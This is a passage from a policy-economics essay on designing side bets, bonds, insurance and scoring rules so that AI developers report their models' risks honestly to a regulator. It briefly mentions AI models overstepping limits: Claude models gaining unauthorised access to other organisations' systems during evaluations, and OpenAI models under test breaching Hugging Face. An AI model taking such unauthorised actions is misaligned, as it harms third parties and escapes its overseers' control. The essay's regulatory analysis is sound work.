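The bet of 20 against 180 works in situation A, but in B it would cost an honest low-risk developer 20 on average. To tell A from B and be right 95% of the time, the regulator would need to observe more than a hundred comparable low-risk models. Instead, it can offer a bet that works in both situations and needs only one such model for comparison. A developer that reports "low" receives 200 if the comparison model has an incident and its own doesn't, pays 200 if the reverse happens, and otherwise pays and receives nothing. In both situations, a low-risk developer is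 as likely to receive 200 as to pay it. A high-risk developer's incident rate is 20 percentage points above the comparison model's in both, so it expects to lose 40 if it reports "low".

This bet also corrects for optimism that applies equally to every model. If a high-risk developer in situation A underestimates every model's risk by five percentage points, it thinks its own model's risk is 25% and the comparison model's is 5%, so it still expects to lose 40 by reporting "low". But if it is optimistic only about its own model, and puts the two risks at 8% and 10%, it expects to gain 4 by reporting "low", as it did with the original bet.

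Fu and colleagues still assume that the bidders know the true distribution exactly. They suggest that critics of Crémer and McLean's auction should focus less on how much the seller knows and more on this assumption and the assumption that bidders will accept a contract under which they only break even on average.

### Whether frontier AI supplies such samples

A regulator of frontier AI would currently struggle to find samples that meet the theorem's requirements, because the samples have to come from the same distribution as the case at hand and models change too fast for that. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into AISI's hardest simulated network, but the two newer OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run. A failure rate measured on one generation of models could therefore be useless for the next.

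The samples also have to be independent. Developers use similar methods, and the four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems all happened in evaluations built by one outside partner. A regulator that counted those cases as four independent samples would overestimate how much it had learned.

A shortage of data is also a problem, at least for rare events. If the six companies covered by the White House accord each released four major models a year, and 10% of these had a serious incident, the regulator would see two or three incidents a year. Test results are much more plentiful, since a laboratory can run the same model on the same task many times. But repeated runs only show how one model behaves, and to design a bet the regulator needs to know how developers' private beliefs are related to their models' risks.

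To judge how accurate a developer's beliefs about risk are, a regulator would need a record of them from before the outcome was known. California, for example, doesn't require developers to state a probability. A regulator could start by asking every developer to file a sealed forecast of specified test results before each release, with no money attached. After a few generations of models, it could check whether the dangerous results that a developer had called 8% likely happened about 8% of the time or closer to 30%. This would help the regulator set the stakes of later bets, and might lead an overconfident developer to revise its beliefs.

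### Beliefs about other developers' beliefs

When other developers' reports settle a bet, the regulator also has to know what developers believe about one another. In the earlier example of two rivals, a developer that reports "low" receives 20 if its rival also reports "low" and pays 80 if the rival reports "high". A high-risk developer thinks its rival is 60% likely to be high-risk, so it expects to lose 40 by lying. Suppose it also thinks that half of all high-risk rivals are sincerely overoptimistic and will report "low". The chance of a "high" report then falls to 30%, and the developer expects to lose only 10. The regulator was right about the 60% but wrong about what the developer thinks its rival believes.

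In principle, a developer's type includes its *higher-order beliefs*, meaning what it believes about its rivals' beliefs, what it thinks they believe about its own, and so on. Amarante (2003), in *Extraction of the Surplus in Standard Auctions*, shows that full extraction can fail when payments depend on only part of this information, as in ordinary auctions, where only the bids count. Two bidders may value an object equally but hold different beliefs about the other bidders, and Crémer and McLean's contract separates them by having each choose a side bet as well as a bid. Amarante also reports that Crémer himself said he wouldn't use one of these auctions to sell something, and that the puzzle was to understand why. A regulator can avoid the problem of higher-order beliefs by settling its bets on tests or incidents, because those outcomes don't depend on what one developer thinks another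 believes.

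## Risk aversion and limited ability to pay

Even if the regulator knows exactly what each type of developer believes, its side bets work only if developers will accept any bet that breaks even on average and can pay whatever they lose. According to Amarante, Robert's *Continuity in auction design* (1991) showed that full surplus extraction can fail if either assumption does not hold. The severity of the failure depends on the size of the bets, which in turn depends on how far apart the developers' beliefs are.

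### The price of taking the bet

For an honest low-risk developer, the bet of $20 million against $180 million is worth zero on average, but its standard deviation is $200 million × √(0.1 × 0.9) = $60 million. A company might dislike this uncertainty because after a large loss it would have to cancel a training run or its managers would lose their jobs. It would then refuse the bet unless the regulator added some compensation.

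For modest stakes, the compensation is roughly the variance of the bet divided by twice the company's *risk tolerance*, T. A company with a risk tolerance of $1 billion is almost indifferent to an even chance of winning $1 billion or losing $500 million. Using the earlier formula for the stakes, the compensation is about

G² × p(1 − p) / (2T × (q − p)²),

where G is the gain from lying, p is the honest developer's probability of an incident and q is its imitator's. With T at 1,000, the bet of 20 against 180 requires about 3,600 / 2,000 = 1.8. Halving the difference between the two beliefs makes the compensation four times as large.

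This approximation overstates the cost of large bets, because a risk-averse developer that lies dislikes the bet too. An exact answer is possible if risk tolerance doesn't depend on wealth, which economists call *constant absolute risk aversion*. Let x be what the developer receives if there is no incident and y what it pays if there is one. The honest developer is indifferent to the bet, and the liar ends up exactly G worse off, when

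(1 − p) × e^(−x/T) + p × e^(y/T) = 1,

(1 − q) × e^(−x/T) + q × e^(y/T) = e^(G/T).

With a gain from lying of 40, a risk tolerance of 1,000 and an honest belief of 10%, the solutions are:

| Imitator's belief | Developer receives if no incident | Developer pays if incident | Average cost to the regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20.6 | 169 | 1.7 |
| 20% | 41.7 | 313 | 6.2 |
| 15% | 85.1 | 551 | 21.6 |
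| 12% | 228 | 1,043 | 101 |

The honest developer earns no rent in any row, because the money in the last column only compensates it for the risk. In the bottom row, the regulator would do better to pay 40 for each "high" report than to use the bet, unless high-risk developers were more than two and a half times as common as low-risk ones. If the imitator's belief were below about 10.4%, no bet would work, however large the prize.

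Risk-averse agents can sometimes be left with no rent. Eső's *An optimal auction with correlated values and risk aversion* (2005) studies buyers with constant absolute risk aversion, each of whom has one of two possible valuations. If the correlation between valuations is above 1/3 or below −1/3, the best auction for a risk-neutral seller extracts all the buyers' surplus, no matter how risk-averse they are. The regulator does worse in the running example, where no bet could separate beliefs of 10% and 30% if the developer's risk tolerance were below about $36 million. One likely reason for the difference is that a bidder who lies still doesn't know whether it will win the object, so risk aversion makes lying less attractive, whereas a developer that avoids safeguards saves $40 million for certain.

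Eső also finds that a sufficiently risk-averse seller wouldn't use full extraction for any positive correlation, even with risk-neutral buyers. A regulator with a fixed annual budget might also be reluctant to use it. With seven low-risk developers whose incidents are independent, there is a 48% chance that none has an incident, in which case the regulator pays out 140 and collects nothing.

A large developer would hardly notice a risk premium of 1.7, so risk aversion is a weak objection when beliefs are as far apart as 10% and 30%. Crémer made a similar point about his own auctions, in a remark quoted by Amarante. His auctions require high payments when correlation is weak, but he said this was "not good enough" to explain why sellers don't use them, because sellers use ordinary auctions even where correlation is quite high.

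### A developer that can pay at most 100

*Limited liability* caps what the developer can be made to pay, either because its assets are limited or because the law sets a limit. Danau and Vinella note that economists sometimes treat it as an extreme form of risk aversion, since it rules out any loss above the cap, however unlikely.

If the cap is 100, the largest bet on which an honest low-risk developer breaks even pays it 11.1 if there is no incident and charges it 100 if there is one. A high-risk developer that takes this bet expects to lose 0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 11.1 = 22.2. It still gains 17.8 by lying. For any cap L, the largest gain that the bet can deter is

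L × (q − p) / (1 − p).

A bet can therefore deter a gain of 40 only if the developer can pay 180. Danau and Vinella's condition for a regulated firm gives the same figure. As the two beliefs converge, the amount a capped bet can deter falls steadily to zero. In Crémer and McLean's theorem, by contrast, even a tiny difference in beliefs removes the whole rent.

The regulator has to deal with the remaining 17.8 in some other way. It could pay 17.8 for each "high" report, which with three high-risk developers would cost 53, instead of 120 without a bet. Or it could require developers that report "low" to adopt safeguards costing 17.8, so that lying saves them less. With seven low-risk developers, that would waste about 124. The bet still helps in both cases, but the regulator no longer gets the right decision for free.

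*Contractual Design with Correlated Information under Limited Liability* (Demougin and Garvie, 1991), the first paper on this problem, considers two kinds of cap. The principal either can't collect money from the agent or can't leave the agent with a loss after any outcome. Whenever the cap binds, the principal can't get the decisions it would choose under full information, and the agent earns a rent.

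Under the first kind of cap, the agent can still lose what it spent on production if the principal withholds payment. Demougin and Garvie find that this possible loss is enough for full extraction if the signal responds strongly enough to the agent's type. Under the second kind, the cap always binds, however informative the signal is. In the running example, if the honest developer can't lose money after any outcome but must break even on average, it can't win anything either, so there is no bet. A signal still helps in Demougin and Garvie's model because it makes decisions less distorted.

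### How much liability three types require

A cap is a bigger problem when there is a medium-risk developer, because the bet meant for that developer has to deter high-risk developers without attracting low-risk ones. In the earlier example, the laboratory tests for two independent hazards, and the low-, medium- and high-risk developers put the probability of each hazard at 10%, 20% and 30% respectively. Medium safeguards cost 10, so a high-risk developer gains 30 by reporting "medium", while a low-risk one loses 10.

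Suppose first that only the high-risk developer might lie. The cheapest bet rewards one outcome and punishes all the others equally, a design that Danau and Vinella trace to Riordan and Sappington, and to later work by Gary-Bobo and Spiegel. This bet pays a developer that reports "medium" 72 if the laboratory finds neither hazard, and charges it 128 otherwise. The high-risk developer expects to lose 30. But a low-risk developer expects to win 34, so it would also report "medium" and gain 24 after buying medium safeguards it didn't need.

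Danau and Vinella show that using three different payments instead of two can help if the agent can afford to lose more than the two-payment bet requires. The earlier bet had three payments: it paid 100 for exactly one hazard, charged 800 for both and paid nothing if there were none. It deters both high-risk and low-risk developers from lying, and no bet on these results can do so with a maximum loss below 800. A developer that can pay between 128 and 800 can therefore afford a bet that deters high-risk developers from lying, but not one that deters both types.

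The 2018 revision of Danau and Vinella's paper finds that in such cases it is generally best to leave a rent to only one of the extreme types. With a cap of 300, the regulator could use the "medium" bet to deter low-risk developers completely and leave high-risk ones a rent of about 14. Or it could deter high-risk developers completely, and then low-risk ones would gain about 18 by lying. The better choice depends mainly on how common each type is. (The 2016 version had concluded that the principal should distort the agent's output and leave no rent at all.)

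### A bet on a catastrophe

The earlier bet on a catastrophe required a payment of almost $20 billion, for beliefs of 0.1% and 0.3%. If a low-risk developer instead puts the chance at 1 in 10,000 and a high-risk one puts it at 1 in 1,000, deterring the same gain of $40 million requires the developer to receive

40 × 0.0001 / 0.0009 = 4.4

if there is no catastrophe, and to pay

40 × 0.9999 / 0.0009 = 44,440

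if there is one, which is more than $44 billion.

Present penalties for false statements are a useful comparison, because they indicate how much lawmakers have been willing to charge a developer. A bet capped at each of these amounts would deter very little:

| Most the developer can pay | Gain from lying that the bet can deter |
|---|---|
| $1 million (California's maximum penalty) | $900 |
| $3 million (New York's, for later violations) | $2,700 |
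| $300 million (EU fine on a turnover of $10 billion) | $270,000 |
| $10 billion | $9 million |
| $44.4 billion | $40 million |

A developer would need a turnover of about $1.5 trillion for the European maximum of 3% of turnover to reach $44 billion. The largest technology companies could probably raise $44 billion from their own assets and by borrowing, but a developer that depends on investors to cover its losses probably couldn't.

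The developer would also have to pay just after a catastrophe. By then victims would be suing it, and its most valuable assets, its models and future sales, might be worth little. The bet is therefore limited to what the developer could pay after losing, which may be far less than the developer is worth when it signs.

Risk aversion makes this problem smaller. Under the first table's assumptions, a penalty of $3.8 billion would be enough to deter the lie if the developer had a risk tolerance of $1 billion, because it would strongly dislike the chance of a huge loss. The regulator's average cost would be about $4.2 million for each honest low-risk developer. But this only works if the developer's owners would bear the whole penalty. If the company would go bankrupt after losing $1 billion, the remaining $2.8 billion wouldn't affect them.

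### Leaving after bad news

A developer that could pay its losses might choose to leave the contract instead. If it can escape the debt by giving up a licence worth W, it will never pay more than W. Suppose W is 50 and the regulator offers the original bet of 20 against 180. A high-risk developer that lies expects to win 0.7 × 20 = 14 and lose 0.3 × 50 = 15, so the bet offsets only 1 of the 40 it gains by lying. An honest low-risk developer expects to make 13. If the regulator redesigns the bet so that honest low-risk developers break even, a high-risk developer that lies still expects to lose only about 11 on it.

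The licence is also likely to be worth least when the developer most wants to leave. After a serious incident, customers may already have stopped using the model, or the regulator may have suspended it. The developer then loses almost nothing by leaving.

If leaving is completely free, the developer, like Demougin and Garvie's agent, can't make a loss after any outcome, so no break-even bet is possible. This explains Krähmer and Strausz's earlier result on agents that can withdraw. A voluntary scheme like the EU code would have this weakness if it included side bets that signatories could escape by leaving. The regulator could prevent that by requiring signatories to pay even if they withdraw, or by collecting the money at the start.

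### Posting the money in advance

With a bond, the developer deposits $180 million when it reports "low". It gets back $200 million if there is no incident, and nothing if there is one. It can't gain by withdrawing, and bankruptcy doesn't matter as long as other creditors have no claim on the deposit.

The bond ties up money that the developer could use elsewhere. Suppose its capital costs it 12% a year and the deposit earns 4%. A one-year bond then costs an honest low-risk developer 8% of 180, or 14.4. Compensating all seven low-risk developers would cost the regulator about 101, slightly less than the 120 it would spend paying the three high-risk developers to be honest. A two-year bond would cost about twice as much, so paying the high-risk developers would be cheaper. For the catastrophe bet, a deposit of $44.4 billion would cost the developer about $3.6 billion a year, to deter a lie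 worth $40 million.

Bonds also exclude honest developers that can't raise the deposit. A small company with a harmless model might have to report "high" and buy safeguards it doesn't need, because it can't finance the bet that would prove its risk is low.

### Compulsory insurance

A regulator could instead require the developer to insure its possible loss, so that the insurer pays the 180. This ensures that somebody can pay, but it can also remove the developer's reason to be honest. Suppose the insurer charges every developer that reports "low" a premium of 18, the average cost of covering a low-risk one. The developer then pays 18 whether or not there is an incident, and receives 20 if there is none. A low-risk developer breaks even. A high-risk developer that lies expects 0.7 × 20 − 18 = −4, so the bet cancels only a tenth of its gain from lying.

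A deductible restores part of the deterrent. If the developer pays the first 100 and the insurer pays the other 80, the premium for a low-risk developer falls to 8. A high-risk developer then loses 24 on average by lying, barely more than the 22 that the regulator could deter without insurance, using a bet capped at 100.

Insurance works fully if the insurer can find out what the developer knows. The insurer would then charge a high-risk developer 54 for the same full cover, and lying would leave that developer with 14 − 54 = −40, as in the original bet. With its own money at risk, the insurer would have good reason to send in inspectors before setting the premium. But if the inspectors could tell the two types apart, the regulator could learn the developer's type from the premium and wouldn't need the developer's report.

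A *surety* is a better fit when the insurer can't tell them apart. It guarantees the payment to the regulator, then recovers what it can from the developer, so the developer still bears its own loss up to the limit of its assets. This solves the problem of a developer that refuses to pay, but not of one that doesn't have enough money.

### Replacing one rare outcome with many common ones

The most promising remedy is to choose a better settling signal. When losses are capped, the best bet pays the developer only after the outcome that most favours the honest type, and charges it the same amount after every other outcome. Let m be the lowest value, over all outcomes, of the imitator's probability divided by the honest developer's. The smallest cap that can deter a gain of G is

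G / (1 − m).

If the two beliefs about the probability of an incident are 10% and 30%, the most favourable outcome is "no incident", so m is 0.7 / 0.9 and the cap is 180. In the catastrophe case, m is 0.999 / 0.9999, so close to 1 that the cap is over 44,000.

Now suppose the bet depends on several independent tests, and that the low-risk and high-risk developers put the chance of failing each one at 10% and 30%. The developer wins only if its model passes them all:

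| Number of tests | Developer receives if all are passed | Developer pays otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 180 |
| 2 | 24 | 101 |
| 5 | 39 | 56 |
| 10 | 81 | 44 |

With two tests, a developer that can pay 100 can almost cover a bet large enough to deter lying for the full gain. As more tests are added, the amount it must be able to pay approaches 40, the gain from lying. This amount can't fall below 40, because a liar's expected loss can't exceed the most it could be charged. As with the two hazards, the tests must be independent given the developer's type.

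The improvement is even larger for catastrophes. Suppose the developer that puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 expects one near miss a year, and the one that puts it at 1 in 1,000 expects three. If near misses follow a Poisson distribution, the regulator can pay the developer $79 million when none occur and charge it $46 million otherwise. This bet deters the same $40 million gain with about a thousandth of the liability.

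This bet can only reveal what a developer believes about near misses. If a danger gave few early signs, two developers could expect the same number of near misses but disagree greatly about catastrophes, and the regulator would have to go back to the bet it couldn't enforce.

### Whether people respond as the theory predicts

Even a developer that can afford its bet might not see that honesty is its best choice. Economists have tested this with scoring rules, which are simpler than side bets.

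Many of these experiments use a scheme designed to remove the effect of risk aversion. Hossain and Okui's *The Binarized Scoring Rule* (2013) describes the scheme, which pays people in chances of winning a fixed prize instead of varying amounts of money. Anyone who wants the best chance of the prize should then report honestly, whatever their attitude to risk. The method works less well for a developer that saves money by lying. A high-risk developer that stated 10% instead of 30% would lower its chance of the prize by four percentage points but save $40 million in cash. To set the prize, the regulator would have to know how the developer compares a small chance of a large sum with a certain $40 million, which depends on the developer's attitude to risk.

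The results are discouraging even when nobody has a reason to lie. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, told students the probability that a computer had selected a red urn rather than a blue one, then asked them to report that probability. A student who stated q had a 1 − (1 − q)² chance of winning $8 if the urn was red, and a 1 − q² chance if it was blue. The experimenters told everyone that accurate reports gave the best chance of winning. One group of 60 also saw exactly how each report would affect their chances, while another group of 60 didn't.

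The students who saw the numbers gave a false report 41.5% of the time, compared with 21.7% for those who didn't. When the true probability was not 50%, the rates were 52.8% and 20.3%. Only the first group's false reports tended to move towards 50%. A third group started without the numbers but learned about them from feedback after each round. Its rate of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

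Small penalties probably explain part of this. A student who knew that the chance of red was 80% but reported 70% lowered their overall chance of winning from 84% to 83%, which lost them eight cents on average. But their chance of winning if the urn was blue rose from 36% to 51%, and some students seem to have valued this as insurance. Students' measured attitudes to risk didn't predict who misreported. When the true probability wasn't 50%, a calculator that worked out the overall chance of winning reduced false reports only from 52.8% to 39.8%.

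A bias towards the middle can also hide real differences. When Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known study of competition, men rated their chance of winning a tournament 15 percentage points higher than women with similar results did. In a version that showed participants the payment details, the gap was 4 points and not statistically significant. A regulator that relied on reports with this bias could miss a difference between low-risk and high-risk developers.

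Later work supports these findings. *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* reanalysed the original data and confirmed the bias towards the middle. Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon (2026), in *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, compared the binarized rule and another incentive scheme with asking people without paying them for accuracy. Both schemes required more time and effort from participants, and neither clearly improved accuracy. The binarized rule led to larger errors than asking without paying for accuracy.

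The closest test of Crémer and McLean's own idea is Nishimura and Hanaki's *On the Performance of the Crémer–McLean Auction*. In one version of their experiment, most bidders in an ordinary second-price auction learned to bid what the object was worth to them. The other version added the lotteries that should extract the full surplus. Over the rounds, fewer bidders entered, and those who entered overbid by more, so full extraction failed.

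Unlike these participants, a developer can hire people to calculate the value of each report, and it might gain or lose tens of millions of dollars rather than eight cents. It would also choose between a few reports, such as "low" and "high", so small errors of judgement would often make no difference. The experiments are therefore weak evidence of how often companies would misreport. They do give a regulator reason to test its contracts on the people who would have to use them, and to make lying clearly worse for the developer than honesty, not just slightly worse. Widening that gap requires larger stakes, which don't work on a developer that can pay only 100.

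## How the bet changes what the developer does

Crémer and McLean's theorem treats what the developer knows and does as fixed. But after reading the contract, a developer can still decide how hard to look for dangers in its model, how carefully to build the model, and how much to let the regulator see. A large bet can affect all three decisions, sometimes for the better.

### Whether testing pays

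Suppose a developer hasn't tested its model. It thinks the model is equally likely to be low-risk or high-risk, so it puts the chance of an incident at 20%. An incident would do $250 million of harm. A private test costing $5 million would show which type the model is. Without the test, the best choice is to install safeguards for $40 million. With it, the developer installs them only if the model is high-risk. If the model is low-risk, the public bears an expected harm of $25 million instead, so the average cost falls to $32.5 million. That saves $7.5 million, which is more than the test costs, so society should want the developer to run it.

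What the developer gains from the test depends on the stakes of the bet attached to "low" reports:

| Bet on "low" | No test, reports "low" | No test, reports "high" | Tests, then reports honestly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 against 180 | −20 | −40 | −25 |
| 30 against 270 | −30 | −40 | −25 |
| 50 against 450 | −50 | −40 | −25 |

Under the original bet, a developer that tests and reports honestly gets 0 half the time and −40 the other half, before paying for the test. That average of −20 is the same as it would get by reporting "low" without testing. Because the contract gives it no gain to offset the cost of the test, it doesn't test, and half of such "low" reports come from developers with high-risk models.

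The larger the stakes, the more it costs the developer to stay ignorant, and once they exceed 25 against 225, it prefers to test. Stakes can also be too large. At 40 against 360 or more, the developer would pay as much as 20 for a test that saves society only 7.5.

Bikhchandani and Obara study this problem with several agents in *Mechanism Design with Information Acquisition* (2011 working paper, published 2017). Each agent secretly chooses how much costly information to gather about an unknown state of the world, decides whether to accept the contract, and then reports. In one of their solutions, each agent's payment reflects the effect of its report on everyone else, so agents gather the efficient amount of information and report it honestly. This works for almost any set of probabilities if the other agents' signals can take at least as many values as the unknown state.

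Strict liability has a similar effect in the example. A developer liable for the full 250 would spend 40 on safeguards without the test and 32.5 on average with it, so it would value the test at 7.5, as society does. But a low-risk developer would expect to pay 25 in damages, whereas the side bet costs it nothing on average.

### Learning how the bet will turn out

A developer can also investigate the signal that settles the bet instead of its own model. In the earlier bet between two rivals, a developer that reports "low" wins 20 if its rival also reports "low" and loses 80 otherwise. A high-risk developer thinks its rival is 40% likely to report "low". If it could learn the rival's report first, it would report "low" when the rival did and otherwise report "high", which loses 40. Its average result would be 0.4 × 20 − 0.6 × 40 = −16 instead of −40, so the information is worth 24. If the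 regulator doubled the stakes of the bet, the information would be worth 32.

Obara's 2003 draft of *The Full Surplus Extraction Theorem with Hidden Actions* describes an auction with the same weakness. Two bidders can each pay to learn more about what the object is worth to them, or pay the same amount to steal the other's information. If the object is valuable enough, the seller can't extract the full surplus while getting the bidders to gather the efficient amount of information, because the bets would have to be so large that stealing information would be more profitable than gathering it.

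Bikhchandani (2010), in *Information acquisition and full surplus extraction*, shows when a seller can avoid this with *robust lotteries*. A robust lottery is a side bet that is worth zero to an honest agent and costs a dishonest one money, whatever else either of them learns. The earlier bet on a comparison model is robust in this sense to knowledge of whether incidents are generally rare or common. It works equally well in either case, so a developer gains nothing by finding out which is true.

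No bet is robust to the developer learning the outcome, because the bet would have to pay zero after every outcome. With a yes/no signal, no bet is robust even to a hint, because a bet that is worth zero at two different probabilities must pay zero on both answers. Bikhchandani and Obara find that robust lotteries almost always exist if the other agents' signals can take at least as many values as there are things the agent could learn. That condition is hard to meet when the agent is an AI developer, which can run thousands of its own tests.

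The seller can also ask agents to report what they have learned about one another. Bikhchandani shows that robust lotteries exist when every agent does so. In the simplest case, from Laohakunakorn's *Essays on Auctions, Mechanism Design, and Repeated Games* (2019), each buyer can learn the others' types perfectly and the seller has each one report them all. If each buyer succeeds only some of the time, the seller may have to leave a rent to a buyer who learns that its rivals place a low value on the object and know nothing about that buyer. For a regulator, it is cheaper to take the earlier precaution of collecting every report before anyone can learn the result.

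### Compulsory tests, payments for findings and deliberate rents

A regulator could try to reduce a developer's ignorance by making testing compulsory, as the two-stage rule proposed by Guerreiro and colleagues does with a limited release. But it is harder for the regulator to check that the developer's staff tried hard to find problems than to check that they ran a required test.

A regulator that requires developers to disclose risks can't rely on that rule to make them test for risks. Polinsky and Shavell (2012), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, find that mandatory disclosure is better if what firms know is taken as fixed, but that firms learn more about their products when they can keep bad news to themselves. Voluntary disclosure may therefore be better overall, including when firms are liable only for negligence. Under strict liability the two rules are equivalent.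 Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, used a different model and concluded instead that sellers should have to disclose, partly because voluntary disclosure leads people to spend too much on gathering information.

Companies also have legal reasons not to look for dangers, or at least not to write down what they find. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) quotes advice warning companies that an engineer's email about a possible design fault could sway a jury. The paper argues that developers will suppress evidence of danger unless the law requires them to document it.

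Getting developers to report completed tests honestly may be easier than getting them to run more tests. In Pei (2015), *Communication with endogenous information acquisition*, an adviser who has to spend resources to gather information passes on all of it in every equilibrium. If developers behaved the same way, their reports would include everything they learned, but could still contain little information about the model's dangers because of the tests they chose not to run.

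A regulator that runs the test can design it so that the developer learns and reports at the same time. *Private Information Design* (Ivanov 2023) shows that a principal (here, the regulator) can get perfect information from an agent (the developer) by secretly choosing at random between two fully informative tests. This works much like the earlier example with the coloured lights, and it has the same weakness if the developer can interpret the result on its own.

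The regulator could also pay for findings. In the example with a bet of 20 against 180, suppose it paid 10 for each "high" report. A developer that tests would then average 0.5 × (−30) − 5 = −20, the same as if it reported "low" without testing, so a payment slightly above 10 makes testing worthwhile. The regulator would pay about 5 per developer on average, which is the price of the test. Bikhchandani and Obara's contract for full extraction likewise reimburses agents for gathering the information the principal wants. But a developer that already knew its model was high-risk would keep the 10 as rent.

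A third approach is to leave the developer a rent that grows with what it knows. Suppose two equally likely types have a 10% and a 30% chance of failing a laboratory test, and the regulator uses the quadratic scoring rule from earlier with K at 500. A developer that doesn't know its type states 20% and expects a score of 420. A developer that knows its type expects 455 if it is low-risk and 395 if it is high-risk, for an average of 425. The extra 5 equals the cost of the private test that reveals its type. If developers could refuse after learning their type, the regulator could charge at most 395 for taking part, and low-risk developers would keep 60. If they had to commit before testing, the regulator could charge 420, and they would keep 5 on average, just enough to cover the test.

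*Auctions with costly information acquisition* (Crémer, Spiegel and Zheng, 2009) shows that a seller who controls when bidders learn their valuations can extract the full surplus even if bidders must pay to learn them.

### When care is a hidden action

A developer's efforts also affect how dangerous the model is. Suppose a low-risk developer that has accepted the bet of 20 against 180 could spend 4 on extra monitoring and cut its chance of an incident from 10% to 7%. Under the bet, the developer ends up 200 worse off if there is an incident than if there isn't, so the monitoring is worth 200 × 0.03 = 6 to it. That is more than the monitoring costs, so the developer buys it. Liability of 200 for an incident would have the same effect.

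Hidden effort can also make a false report cheaper. Suppose a high-risk developer could secretly spend 10 to reduce its risk from 30% to 20%. If it then reported "low", it would expect to lose 20 on the bet, for a total cost of 30. That is 10 less than the cost of the safeguards, but the public would face an expected harm of 50. The regulator would have to raise the stakes to 30 against 270 to deter this.

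Obara (2008) extends convex independence to cover such combinations. In that model, the principal commits to a contract, agents take hidden actions that affect which types they become, and then they report. Let a* be the action that the principal wants, and let π(k | t, a) be the probability that type t gives to outcome k after taking action a. Full extraction requires that no type t has a belief of the form

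π(k | t, a*) = Σ w(s, a) π(k | s, a) for every outcome k,

where the sum runs over every pair of a type s and an action a except the pair (t, a*), and the weights w(s, a) are non-negative and add up to one. An honest type's belief must therefore differ from every mixture of what it, or any other type, might believe after doing something else. Obara proves that this condition is sufficient. Under some mild extra assumptions, it is also necessary if the contract has to work whatever the agents' payoffs are.

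The proof uses the same hyperplane as before, but the bet must also cost money to any agent that took the wrong action.

Each possible action adds more beliefs to rule out, so the condition is much harder to meet than the original one. If n agents settle one another's bets, and all have the same number of types and the same number of actions, Obara finds that the condition normally holds only when each agent has at most n − 1 actions. For the six companies covered by the White House accord, that would mean at most five ways each to build, test and monitor a model.

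Obara gets around this by having agents choose their actions partly at random and report both their type and what they did. The principal can then almost always extract nearly the full surplus. A regulator using this approach would have to design a contract under which developers sometimes choose to be careless.

If the principal sets the terms only after agents have acted, the agents choose the cheapest action because they expect the principal to take whatever their efforts produce. So a regulator that wants developers to spend money on safety should announce its bets before they train the model.

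### Which lies call for which bet

The effect of a bet on care depends on the lie it has to deter:

| False report | Bet needed to deter it | Effect on care |
|---|---|---|
| A high-risk developer reports "low" | Charges the developer for a bad outcome | Encourages care |
| A low-risk developer reports "high" | Pays the developer for a bad outcome | Discourages care |
| Either one reports "medium" | Pays for a result that the medium type finds more likely than the others do | Can encourage the developer to aim for that result |

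Most of the incentives push developers to understate risk, so the first kind of bet is the natural one. The second becomes necessary if a "high" report is too attractive. Suppose safeguards cost 40, but the regulator overestimates this and pays 50 for each "high" report. A low-risk developer then gains 10 by reporting "high". To deter it, the regulator could attach a bet to that report that pays 35 if the unprotected model fails a laboratory test and charges 15 if it passes. A high-risk developer breaks even on this bet, and a low-risk one expects to lose 10. But any developer that has accepted the bet is 50 better off if its model fails than if it passes. The regulator could more simply cut the payment to 40.

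The two-hazard bet that protects a "medium" report, and pays 640 for exactly one hazard, is a subtler case. If the cyber and biological hazards are independent and have probabilities p and q, the bet is worth

−4,000 × (p − 0.2) × (q − 0.2).

As long as one hazard stays at 20%, the developer can't gain by changing the other. But if it eliminates the biological hazard, each extra percentage point on the chance of the cyber hazard is worth $8 million to it. It pays $160 million if it eliminates the cyber hazard too, and receives $640 million if it makes sure the cyber hazard is present.

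Scoring rules have a similar flaw, because they reward predictable outcomes as well as honest forecasts. With K at 1,000, a developer whose model is 60% likely to fail expects a score of 760. Lowering the chance of failure to 50% would reduce the expected score to 750, while raising it to 70% would increase the score to 790.

A company that lets its staff bet on whether a product will launch successfully gives some of them a reason to sabotage it. *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions* (Shi, Conitzer and Guo, 2009), which gives this example, identifies all the proper scoring rules that avoid such incentives. With n forecasters, a mechanism that avoids them costs, in the worst case, on the order of n times as much as one that doesn't. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) finds a simple class of rules that removes the reward for manipulation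 when the user can audit forecasters and penalise those who fail the audit.

A forecast can also change the outcome without sabotage, as when a "high" report leads to safeguards that prevent the incident. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) show in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that for yes/no outcomes, if the forecast's influence is limited, some scoring rules make the best-scoring report as close to accurate as desired. They prove that this is impossible with more than two outcomes. Finer test grades, which help protect a "medium" report, could therefore reward inaccurate reports if the report affected the grade. The regulator can avoid this by having the developer hand over a copy of the model before reporting, then testing that copy with the safeguards removed.

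Depositing a copy of the model also stops a developer from making it worse after accepting a bet that rewards failure. But a developer that knew the terms before training could still train a worse model. To deter this, the developer's total loss from a bad outcome, including liability and lost customers, has to exceed what the bet pays.

### Hiding incidents and preparing for known tests

Concealment is also a hidden action, but it changes what the regulator sees, not the danger itself. Under the bet of 20 against 180, hiding an incident is worth 200 to the developer. Larger stakes increase that gain, as they did when the developer's own reports settled the bet.

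The regulator can respond by charging more for an incident that someone else discovers. If outsiders find a share d of the incidents that developers try to hide, the charge for a hidden incident has to be at least

200 / d − 20.

The charge is 380 if outsiders find half of the incidents and 1,980 if they find a tenth. Developers that disclose their incidents never pay it, so the original bet still works as intended. Imperfect independent monitoring is enough if the developer can afford the higher charge.

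Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) suggested a related idea, safe-harbour rules that protect developers from some liability when they disclose risks. With a side bet, this protection should cover only the extra charge. If disclosure also cancelled the ordinary loss of 180, a high-risk developer could report "low", admit to any incident and lose nothing.

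The contract also has to define an incident clearly enough that a developer can't simply decide it didn't have one. The legal research group LawAI found it far from clear that the reporting laws in California, New York and Illinois covered the 2026 breach of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI models that were being tested.

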